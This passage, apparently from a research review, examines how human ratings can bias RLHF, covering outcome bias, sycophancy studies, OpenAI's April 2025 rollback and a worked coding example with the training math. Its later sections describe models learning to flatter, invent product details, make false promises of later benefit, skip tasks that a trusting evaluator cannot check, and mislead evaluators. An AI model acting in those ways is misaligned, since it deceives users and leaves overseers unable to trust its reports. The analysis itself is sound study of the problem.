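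The study doesn't show whether students failed to see the later benefit or saw it and discounted it. Students rate a calculus professor before they have taken engineering, so the whole result could arise because they can't yet observe the benefit. But a student might also recognize that a professor is teaching something useful and resent the extra work, which would be discounting. Asking the same students to rate the professor again after the engineering course would help separate these explanations.

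### Voters and disaster spending

Elections resemble training on human feedback in that politicians who want to keep their jobs have a reason to do more of what voters reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether voters reward the US president's party for relief payments after disasters and for preparedness, such as flood control. They compared changes in federal spending with changes in the vote in the same counties across five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

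Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over the long run. On average, the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

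Projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better with voters than longer ones, which suggests that confusion over which president deserved the credit wasn't the problem. Relief spending over the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters weren't responding only to the most recent spending. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but shared forms of relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so it is hard to tell from this study whether voters were reluctant to reward late benefits or shared ones.

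*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do value preparation. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also considered hypothetical governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. Participants still preferred prevention after reading arguments for both sides, and a second survey in 2023 found the same preference.

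Both results can be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. The news covers floods and the payments that follow, but not the floods that levees prevent. The surveys removed this difference by telling people what each governor had done. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters noticed larger projects more than smaller ones, but they had no measure of news coverage. They also describe a possible exception, Project Impact, which gave 57 communities preparedness grants and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, while Democrats were in office, the Democratic presidential vote did 1.9% better in those communities than elsewhere, although other differences between the communities could explain this.

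People may not act on what they say in surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 statewide referendums since 1990 that legislatures had put on the ballot and that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general. That is a small sample, and some of the votes followed disasters. Healy and Malhotra attribute one of these, California's approval of flood-control bonds in 2006, to the attention Hurricane Katrina had brought to the danger of flooding.

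The surveys are therefore good evidence that people who know about a policy don't strongly discount its later benefits, and they make poor visibility a more likely explanation for the election results. They also show how voters could make the opposite error and expect too much from a policy. Participants learned that a governor had spent more on prevention, but not whether the projects worked, so a politician could earn the same support with a useless levee.

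### Judging a decision by its luck

When evaluators can't see a benefit in advance, developers could wait until it arrives to ask for feedback, but people who know how a decision turned out often judge it by the result, even when the result depended on chance. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, called this outcome bias and tested it by giving evaluators all the relevant information that the decision maker had.

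In one case, a 55-year-old man has heart pain that keeps him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He would live longer on average with the operation, because a 92% chance of 15 more years is worth 13.8 years, compared with 10 without it. In some versions his physician decides to operate, and in others the man makes the decision himself. The operation succeeds in some versions, and the man dies from it in others. Twenty students rated the decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

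Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| Study | Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
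| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The repeat study probably found larger gaps because each online worker saw only one ending. Baron and Hershey's students saw both, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. An evaluator who checks on real results is like the online workers, since a decision turns out only one way.

Telling raters to ignore luck may not be enough. Most of the online workers thought the outcome should count in judging the decision, but even those who said it shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success, by 0.64 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise. Baron and Hershey suggest that a death draws attention to the risk as an argument against operating, and that this argument stays prominent even when people try to set the result aside.

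Using results to judge a decision is often reasonable. Results can reveal what the decision maker knew, and a series of them can show that a risk is greater than people thought. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive evaluators about what they knew. That applies to a model like the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained, which had learned to exaggerate. But it is a mistake to let one result override odds that the evaluator already knows.

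Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, can lead people to penalize a sound delayed-payoff action that had bad luck or reward a reckless one that had good luck. A longer delay leaves more time for luck to affect the result. This bias is distinct from undervaluing later benefits or having inflated expectations of them.

### Paid annotators and experts

The outcome bias results probably apply to paid annotators, whom developers hire to judge models' outputs, because Aiyer and colleagues studied people who do paid online tasks. The other findings are harder to apply. Like the players of the delivery game, an annotator who compares two bug fixes doesn't bear the early downside or wait for the benefit, so discounting is less likely. Annotators who never learn what happened to the code also have no delayed information to neglect. For them, the most likely problem is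 that they can't observe the benefit. Users rating their own conversations with a chatbot are closer to the academy's students, since they do the work and may later enjoy the benefit.

If developers start sending annotators later results, the annotators could neglect those results. The color and pattern experiments suggest that people may learn too little from a result that arrives separately, even if it comes only a few seconds later. Showing the immediate and later effects together, next to the original action, might reduce this neglect, but Cotet and colleagues did not test that.

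There is less evidence on experts. Baron and Hershey describe an earlier study in which nurses read about colleagues' lapses, such as leaving a bed rail down, and held them more responsible if the patient came to harm. In another study, managers counted good outcomes as a reason to approve of other managers' decisions. The experts in both studies lacked some of what the decision maker knew, so they may have been drawing sensible conclusions from the results.

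Expertise should help most when the expert has seen how similar actions turned out. An engineer who has maintained the same program for years has a better basis for judging a restructuring than one who moves to a new project after every release. But long experience may not correct the bias by itself, because practice strengthened it in the color and pattern tasks. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators, despite their professional experience, wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. At the Air Force Academy, senior professors were better at producing later benefits, but Carrell and West did not test whether they were better at recognizing such benefits in a colleague's teaching.

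## Ratings of AI answers at once and later

Students at the Air Force Academy rated each professor only once, but AI researchers can have the same person rate an answer twice, first on reading it and again after using it. The change between the ratings helps distinguish the two errors an evaluator can make about the future.

In the coding example, the evaluator who gave restructuring a 2 should raise the score to 5 once later work has become easier. The evaluator whom the agent misled about the second program should lower the score from 5 to 1. A rise therefore suggests that the evaluator undervalued the action at first, and a fall suggests that the evaluator had inflated expectations or didn't foresee a harm. Most of the evidence on AI assistants concerns answers that people rated too highly at first.

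### The same answer, two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that collects immediate and later ratings while people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as usual. It looks for conversations on nine topics where people are likely to act on an answer, including travel, shopping, homework and job applications. When it finds one, it shows a pop-up where the user rates the answer on five-point scales.

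The extension then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic as the conversation and shares enough of its words with it, the extension shows a second pop-up. This contains the original question and answer with a summary of what the user has done since, and asks whether they would now rate the answer differently. Someone planning a trip might rate the suggested destinations right away and again after opening a booking confirmation email.

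Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

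If a rise in harmfulness counts as unfavorable, 132 of the 161 revisions were unfavorable and 29 were favorable, so the main error was overrating. Revisions to relevance were the most mixed, with a third going up.

Only the change in trust passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05. With five qualities tested, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is roughly 23%, assuming the tests are independent. The data are also limited. The p-value for clarity was 0.068, which this kind of test gives when just four observations all fall. If 29 independent ratings had all fallen, it would be far below 0.001. The researchers therefore probably compared participants rather than conversations. That would be the right choice, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it leaves at most eight data points.

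Interviews suggest why people changed their minds. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and ended up with less food than expected. BITE hadn't recorded that conversation, but the example shows how using an answer can expose its faults. A third kept the attractions and hotels from a suggested itinerary but changed the schedule and checked prices elsewhere.

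Some of the downward drift may have other causes. The repeated surveys made one participant more aware that chatbots tend to be overly affirming, and more critical of them. A comparison group that rated answers twice without learning anything new in between would have shown how much of the change came from being asked again. Ratings that start near the top of a five-point scale also have more room to fall than to rise, which could hide some cases where people undervalued an answer at first.

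A matching email also does not prove that anyone acted on the answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat it only as a good moment to ask for a rating. About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, and two days is too short to show whether an explanation helped on an exam a month later. The first pop-up also asked about usefulness, the quality closest to a later payoff, but the published comparison covers only the five qualities in the table. BITE shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings in everyday life, and it gives weak evidence that early ratings are too generous.

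### After people act on the advice

A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked at ratings from ordinary users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The researchers studied disempowerment, their term for when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

Transcripts rarely show whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. For example, if a user wonders whether a partner is manipulative, Claude might confirm the suspicion without question or write a complete breakup message for the user to send. A language model graded each conversation, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human grader's on a four-level scale.

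The researchers applied these grades to over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or reporting an action based on a false belief. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs of actual harm |
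|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People who regretted their actions had often sent romantic interests or relatives messages that Claude drafted. Some wrote that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Their low ratings fit a pattern in which people like advice at first but think less of it after acting on it.

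But no user rated the same conversation twice, so the study can only compare different conversations. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it is unclear which answer a user liked or disliked. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify actual harm, and people who express regret can be expected to give fewer thumbs up. Users who regretted a message but never came back to say so don't appear among the cases of actual harm. Anthropic also notes in its summary of the work that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

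People again appear to overrate the answers, and when an answer concerns a belief, the overrating seems to last. People who adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation favorably. Most kept the belief even when the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships or legal trouble. Asking for a rating later would not help much if the person still can't tell that the answer was wrong.

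Cases like these are rare. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%, though both figures are probably too low. Potential for harm was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, but it appeared in less than 1% of those about software development, so the study is weak evidence of how people rate two ways of fixing a bug.

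Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model scored answers the way users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude write up to 32 responses to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best. Selecting from more responses didn't much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This reward model did not simply copy the bias in the thumbs data, but it didn't correct it either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

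### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can keep the situation the same and change only the answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this with advice about personal conflicts. Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. On average, the 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

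The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The second experiment also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns.

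Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the advice, how right they felt they had been, and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing rather than the disapproving advice, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Rated quality | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
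| Imagined conflict, varied style | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

So people preferred the advice that made them less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing advice. Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

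Participants gave all of these answers in a single session. Cheng and colleagues did not check later whether anyone had apologized, whether the relationship had improved, or whether people still thought the advice was good. The experiments compare people's immediate ratings with their intentions at the time, and those intentions are only weak evidence of what might happen later.

Even so, this is the closest the *Science* study comes to an action that pays off later. Being told that you were wrong is unpleasant, and the benefit, if there is one, comes when the relationship recovers. The gap in ratings could mean that people overrated the flattering reply, underrated the critical one, or both. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how well each piece of advice eventually worked, which a comparison of two answers doesn't do.

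The live chats are harder to interpret because no outside group judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, and being less willing to repair the relationship wasn't a mistake for them. The critical advice also expressed outright disapproval. A more tactful reply might have kept people willing to apologize and received better ratings than the critical advice did. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because readers often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet support.

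### Three weeks with the same assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to see through flattery after enough of it. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI discussed a personal topic with it every other day and rated each conversation.

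Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral or challenging one did. They also felt more understood as time went on, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. But they reported being less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). This difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

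Participants rated new conversations, so these ratings don't show how they would have revised their old ones. They do show that continued use did not remove the preference for sycophantic AI. The likely error is again overrating, since the high ratings came with a slightly worse result outside the conversation. Participants couldn't easily connect the two, because nobody can compare their own friendships with how satisfying they would have been without the AI.

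The wording of the question may also affect the ratings. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic AI much higher for emotional support and validation, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Evaluators might therefore be less biased if developers asked specifically about the advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave sycophantic advice higher ratings for response quality, but they compared it with disapproval rather than a neutral reply, and "quality" covers more than the usefulness of the advice.

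### What OpenAI missed in April 2025

The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how immediate approval can mislead a developer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

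Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. The users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive results from users. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later.

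The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users rate flattery too highly, a model trained partly on their thumbs ratings will do well on a test that counts the same kind of rating. The test could show that people liked the update, but not that it was good for them. In this case, the useful warning came from different evaluators at about the same time, not from the same users later.

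OpenAI's account describes overrating but gives no example of a good answer whose benefits came too late for users to reward. In its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The three-week experiment gives some reason for caution about this plan, because people can stay satisfied with a sycophantic assistant for as long as researchers keep surveying them.

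### Answers that people may underrate

None of these studies took an answer with a clear early drawback and tracked it until its benefit arrived, so they provide very little direct evidence that people undervalue AI models' actions when the benefits are delayed.

BITE recorded 29 favorable revisions. In one, a participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several research papers and worked on the project before rating the answer again. The participant raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy, explaining that there had been more time to reflect on the answer. The participant had underrated the answer at first, but had already called it very relevant, so nothing suggests that it had seemed burdensome or unhelpful at the time. A small rise like this would not turn a rejected answer into a preferred one.

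Critical feedback on writing is a better candidate, because it is less pleasant to read than praise but should lead to a better text. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 198 people to write two emails and revise them with feedback from an AI. They gave the same model four sets of instructions. One set put accuracy and independent judgment first, two called for different degrees of sycophancy, and one didn't specify a manner.

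When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, the version instructed to be accurate was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

That would be evidence of undervaluation if its feedback had led to better emails, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the versions. People might still have learned something that would improve the next email they wrote alone, but Naveed and Fain did not test this.

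Tutoring would make a stronger test. Some students could use an AI tutor that gives them the answer, while others use one that offers hints and makes them work it out. The students would rate their tutor on a five-point scale right after the lesson and again after an exam taken without help. The numbers below are invented to show two possible results.

| | After the lesson | After the exam, result A | After the exam, result B |
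|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives answers | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

In result A, both ratings fall by half a point and the order stays the same. A developer who trains on comparisons would therefore choose the same tutor with either set of ratings, despite the early overrating. In result B, the order reverses, so training on the early ratings would have favored the wrong tutor. If the exam results also showed that students learned more from hints, that would be good evidence that the early ratings undervalued hints.

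BITE can't distinguish between these results, because its participants rated each answer without an alternative to compare it with. People might come to trust answers less in general and still make the same choices between them. But if the hint tutor's rating fell slightly while the other tutor's fell a lot, early ratings would still have been biased against hints, even though nobody had raised a rating.

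The same design would work for code. Reviewers could compare a quick patch with a cleaner restructuring, then compare them again after building on each for a month. A clarifying question could be tested within a single conversation, since it delays the answer to improve it. Denton and colleagues' concern about displaced learning also implies a reversal like result B.

Each of these tests would also need a measure of the result that doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion, such as exam scores or the time needed for later changes to the code. Otherwise outcome bias could produce a false reversal. For example, a student who happened to get easy exam questions might give the tutor too much credit afterwards, and the higher rating would look like evidence of a benefit the student had failed to foresee.

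## How a biased judgment becomes a biased policy

It is still uncertain how often evaluators undervalue the later benefits of an AI model's actions. The effects of such an error are easier to work out, because each stage of RLHF has a standard mathematical description and the coding example provides the numbers.

### From ratings to behavior

An evaluator who counts half of the later benefit scores restructuring at 2 and the patch at 3. The formula that turned the scores of two clips into a probability converts this difference of −1 into a 27% chance that restructuring wins the comparison. If the evaluator counted all of the later benefit, restructuring would score 2 points higher than the patch and its chance of winning would be 88%.

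The reward model learns only from these choices. To predict that the evaluator chooses restructuring over the patch 27% of the time, it has to score restructuring about 1 point lower, because the natural logarithm of 0.27/0.73 is about −1. A reward model that fits the choices perfectly therefore reproduces the evaluator's error in full.

The last stage weighs this reward against the penalty for leaving the starting model. Let p be the probability that the trained model restructures, p₀ the probability that the starting model does, d the reward for restructuring minus the reward for patching, and λ the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes:

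p·d − λ [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. At the best value of p, a tiny change in p brings no further gain, so the derivative is zero:

d − λ [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0

Rearranging this gives the odds of restructuring after training:

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(d/λ)

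Training thus multiplies the starting odds by e^(d/λ). Suppose the starting model restructures half the time, so its odds are 1, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If d is −1, the new odds are e^(−2), or about 0.135, and the model restructures about 12% of the time. With full credit, d is 2, so the odds are e^4, or about 55, and the model restructures about 98% of the time. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses its general form, which covers any number of responses.

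The biased training makes the model worse than it was at the start. Restructuring is really worth 5 and the patch 3, so the average value of the model's choices falls from 4, when it chose each equally often, to 3.2 after training. But the evaluator's average score rises from 2.5 to 2.9, so a developer who checked progress with the same evaluator would think the training had worked.

A milder error does less damage. An evaluator with w = 0.7 still slightly prefers restructuring, so training raises the rate of restructuring from 50% to 60%, far short of 98%. The starting model matters too. If it already restructures 99% of the time, training with the w = 0.5 evaluator lowers that only to 93%.

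### More labels and stronger training

If the developer collects 100 comparisons, restructuring should win about 27, but luck could easily make it 18 or 36. With 10,000 comparisons, the share will almost certainly be within a point of 27%. More labels reduce the noise, but they bring the estimate closer to 27%, not to the 88% an accurate evaluator would give. Shapira and colleagues and Lang and colleagues each analyze reward learning with unlimited data, and the evaluators' bias remains in both cases.

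Collecting labels from different evaluators can help where collecting more from the same ones can't. If half of the comparisons came from people with w = 1 and half from people with w = 0.5, evaluators would prefer restructuring in about 58% of them, and the trained model would restructure 65% of the time.

Stronger optimization makes the bias worse. Lowering the penalty weight lets the policy move further toward whatever the reward model favors:

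| Penalty weight | Restructures if w = 0.5 | If w = 0.7 | If w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 52% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 69% | over 99.9% |

Keeping only the highest-scoring of several responses, without further training, has a similar effect. With four responses from the 50/50 starting model, restructuring is selected only if all four responses restructure, which happens about 6% of the time. The method depends only on which option scores higher, so even a tiny scoring error can have a large effect if it reverses the order.

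Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of amplification on sycophancy. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Agreeing with a false statement is a different error from undervaluing a later benefit, but the mathematics of amplification is the same.

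They also propose subtracting just enough from the reward for an unwanted behavior that training no longer makes it more common. In the coding example, subtracting 1 from the patch's reward would keep the model at 50%, and subtracting 3 would bring it to 98%. Knowing when to apply this correction is difficult. A program can compare a suggested answer with known facts, but to recognize a shortsighted patch it would have to forecast the benefit that the evaluator missed.

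Meta's AI chatbot shows a similar tradeoff in a real product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users would respond to a message with a heart emoji. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, giving it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests, a weight of 0.1 increased heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight rose, and safety scores also fell. With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

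### What the model can learn to do instead

The calculation so far gives the model only two actions, but a real model can also change how its work looks to the evaluator. It could restructure the code and then spend time demonstrating how much easier the next change will be. Or it could patch the bug and falsely claim that the patch will save work later.

Suppose the demonstration reduces the payoff by 0.5 and raises the evaluator's w from 0.5 to 0.9. The false promise makes the evaluator expect a later benefit of 4, of which this evaluator counts half. The last two columns show how often a trained model would choose each action if all available actions were equally likely before training and the penalty weight were again 0.5.

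| Action | True value | Judged value | Share without the false promise | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructure | 5 | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Patch | 3 | 3 | 14% | 2% |
| Restructure and demonstrate | 4.5 | 3.9 | 84% | 10% |
| Patch with a false promise | 3 | 5 | not available | 88% |

If the model can't make the false promise, undervaluation mostly leads it to make its progress visible. The demonstration wastes some effort, but the result is still much better than the patch. Asking models to explain the later benefits of their actions could therefore help if the explanations are honest.

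Once the false promise is available, the evaluator rates it well above the other options, even while discounting every later benefit by half. The same person can undervalue real benefits and still believe in invented ones. Whether a model learns to neglect later benefits or to invent them depends on what it happens to try during training and on what the evaluator can check.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

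Lang and colleagues give a general theory of this problem. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the agent's behavior by its expected total reward under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the policy that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best one available.

The theory measures how far the evaluator's estimate is above or below the truth, and defines two failures by comparing the trained policy with one that earns the most real reward. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy looks better than the best policy, and the evaluator overestimates its results more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the trained policy's results less than the best policy's, but the trained policy earns less real reward.

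In one of their examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install an add-on called NumPy. The evaluator sees only a log. By default, the log shows an error if the installation fails and nothing if it succeeds. A "verbose" setting records success too, but it fills the log with text the evaluator would rather not read. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that the long log subtracts 1 from the payoff. If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the installation succeeded or the agent never tried.

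| Action | True value | Apparent value if the evaluator thinks an empty log means success with 90% probability | With 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting evaluator trains an agent that doesn't try, because the agent gets credit for work it never did and avoids the risk of a visible failure. This behavior is called deceptive inflation. The skeptical evaluator trains an agent that gives up some reward to prove its success, which is called overjustification. When Lang and colleagues simulated RLHF with these success rates and beliefs, the trained agents made the same two choices.

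They also prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The result extends to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

A delayed benefit fits this theory if everything that happens after the rating counts as something the evaluator doesn't see. Trusting an empty log then resembles inflated expectation, and distrusting it resembles undervaluation. But the formal definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. An agent that patches the bug also meets it, even though the agent has justified nothing and has only avoided an action the evaluator would underrate. It meets the definition because the evaluator underestimates the value of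 restructuring by 3 and of the patch by 0, and the patch has a lower true value.

If a developer knew exactly what evaluators believe on seeing a given log, the learning algorithm could account for those beliefs. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given this knowledge found it in three. Developers would rarely know this much about real evaluators. In the coding example, a developer can infer only the later benefit multiplied by w from the evaluators' choices, so an evaluator who gives half credit for a benefit of 6 would choose the same way as one who gives full credit for a benefit of 3.

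### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) give experimental evidence of a model learning to improve appearances. They trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time. The models then learned to write messages like the one that most of the audience preferred. In one version of the training, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

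In that version, the trained Qwen won 50.5% of sales comparisons against the untrained model, 53.0% of election comparisons and 57.5% of social media comparisons. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. Another model, GPT-4o, checked how often the messages had various problems.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
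| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained one invented "soft and flexible silicone material".

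El and Zou's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. Its figure of 188.6% more disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and leaves out the fall in Llama's rate. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen under the other version of the training. The table above shows more clearly how much harm came with each gain.

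The audience was artificial, but the gain in approval carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The study supports the prediction that models will learn to oversell, since a buyer who expects silicone and receives something else has been led to expect too much. It can't show whether models also learn to avoid actions that pay off later, because none of its tasks offered a choice between a quick benefit and a larger, later one.

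*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on imperfect rewards taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and working programs, correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators marked themselves as unsure. A developer who trains on real results may therefore see little improvement in the ratings, because a model that learns to do better work doesn't automatically learn to make it look better.

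### Does short-sightedness spread beyond the rated task?

A coding agent that learns to patch too often may have learned a narrow lesson, such as avoiding large changes to code. Or it may have learned to prefer quick benefits in general, which would also make its advice about savings or studying more short-sighted. The narrow lesson is plausible because preference training often strengthens simple features that people reward. In *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to get higher ratings.

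To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to train a model on short-sighted ratings for one kind of task, then compare its time preference on very different tasks before and after the training. No study appears to have done this. Researchers have measured the time preferences of many finished models, usually by offering them a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later.

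Findings on how patient language models are have changed over time. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people, and *LLM economicus?* (2024) reported the same of every model it tested. But in *Artificial Finance* (2025), seven models ranked near the patient end of a comparison with people from 53 countries. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discount the future several times less steeply than people do. In the usual formula, a reward that arrives after D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its full value now. The paper puts k at about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the models, so $100 in a month would be worth about $72 now to a typical person and at least $87 to the models.

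GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained with RLHF, and so were most of the more patient chatbots that followed them. This is evidence that RLHF does not always make models impatient, but we can't learn much from it about the effect of short-sighted ratings in particular, because the models also differ in size, data and the rest of their training.

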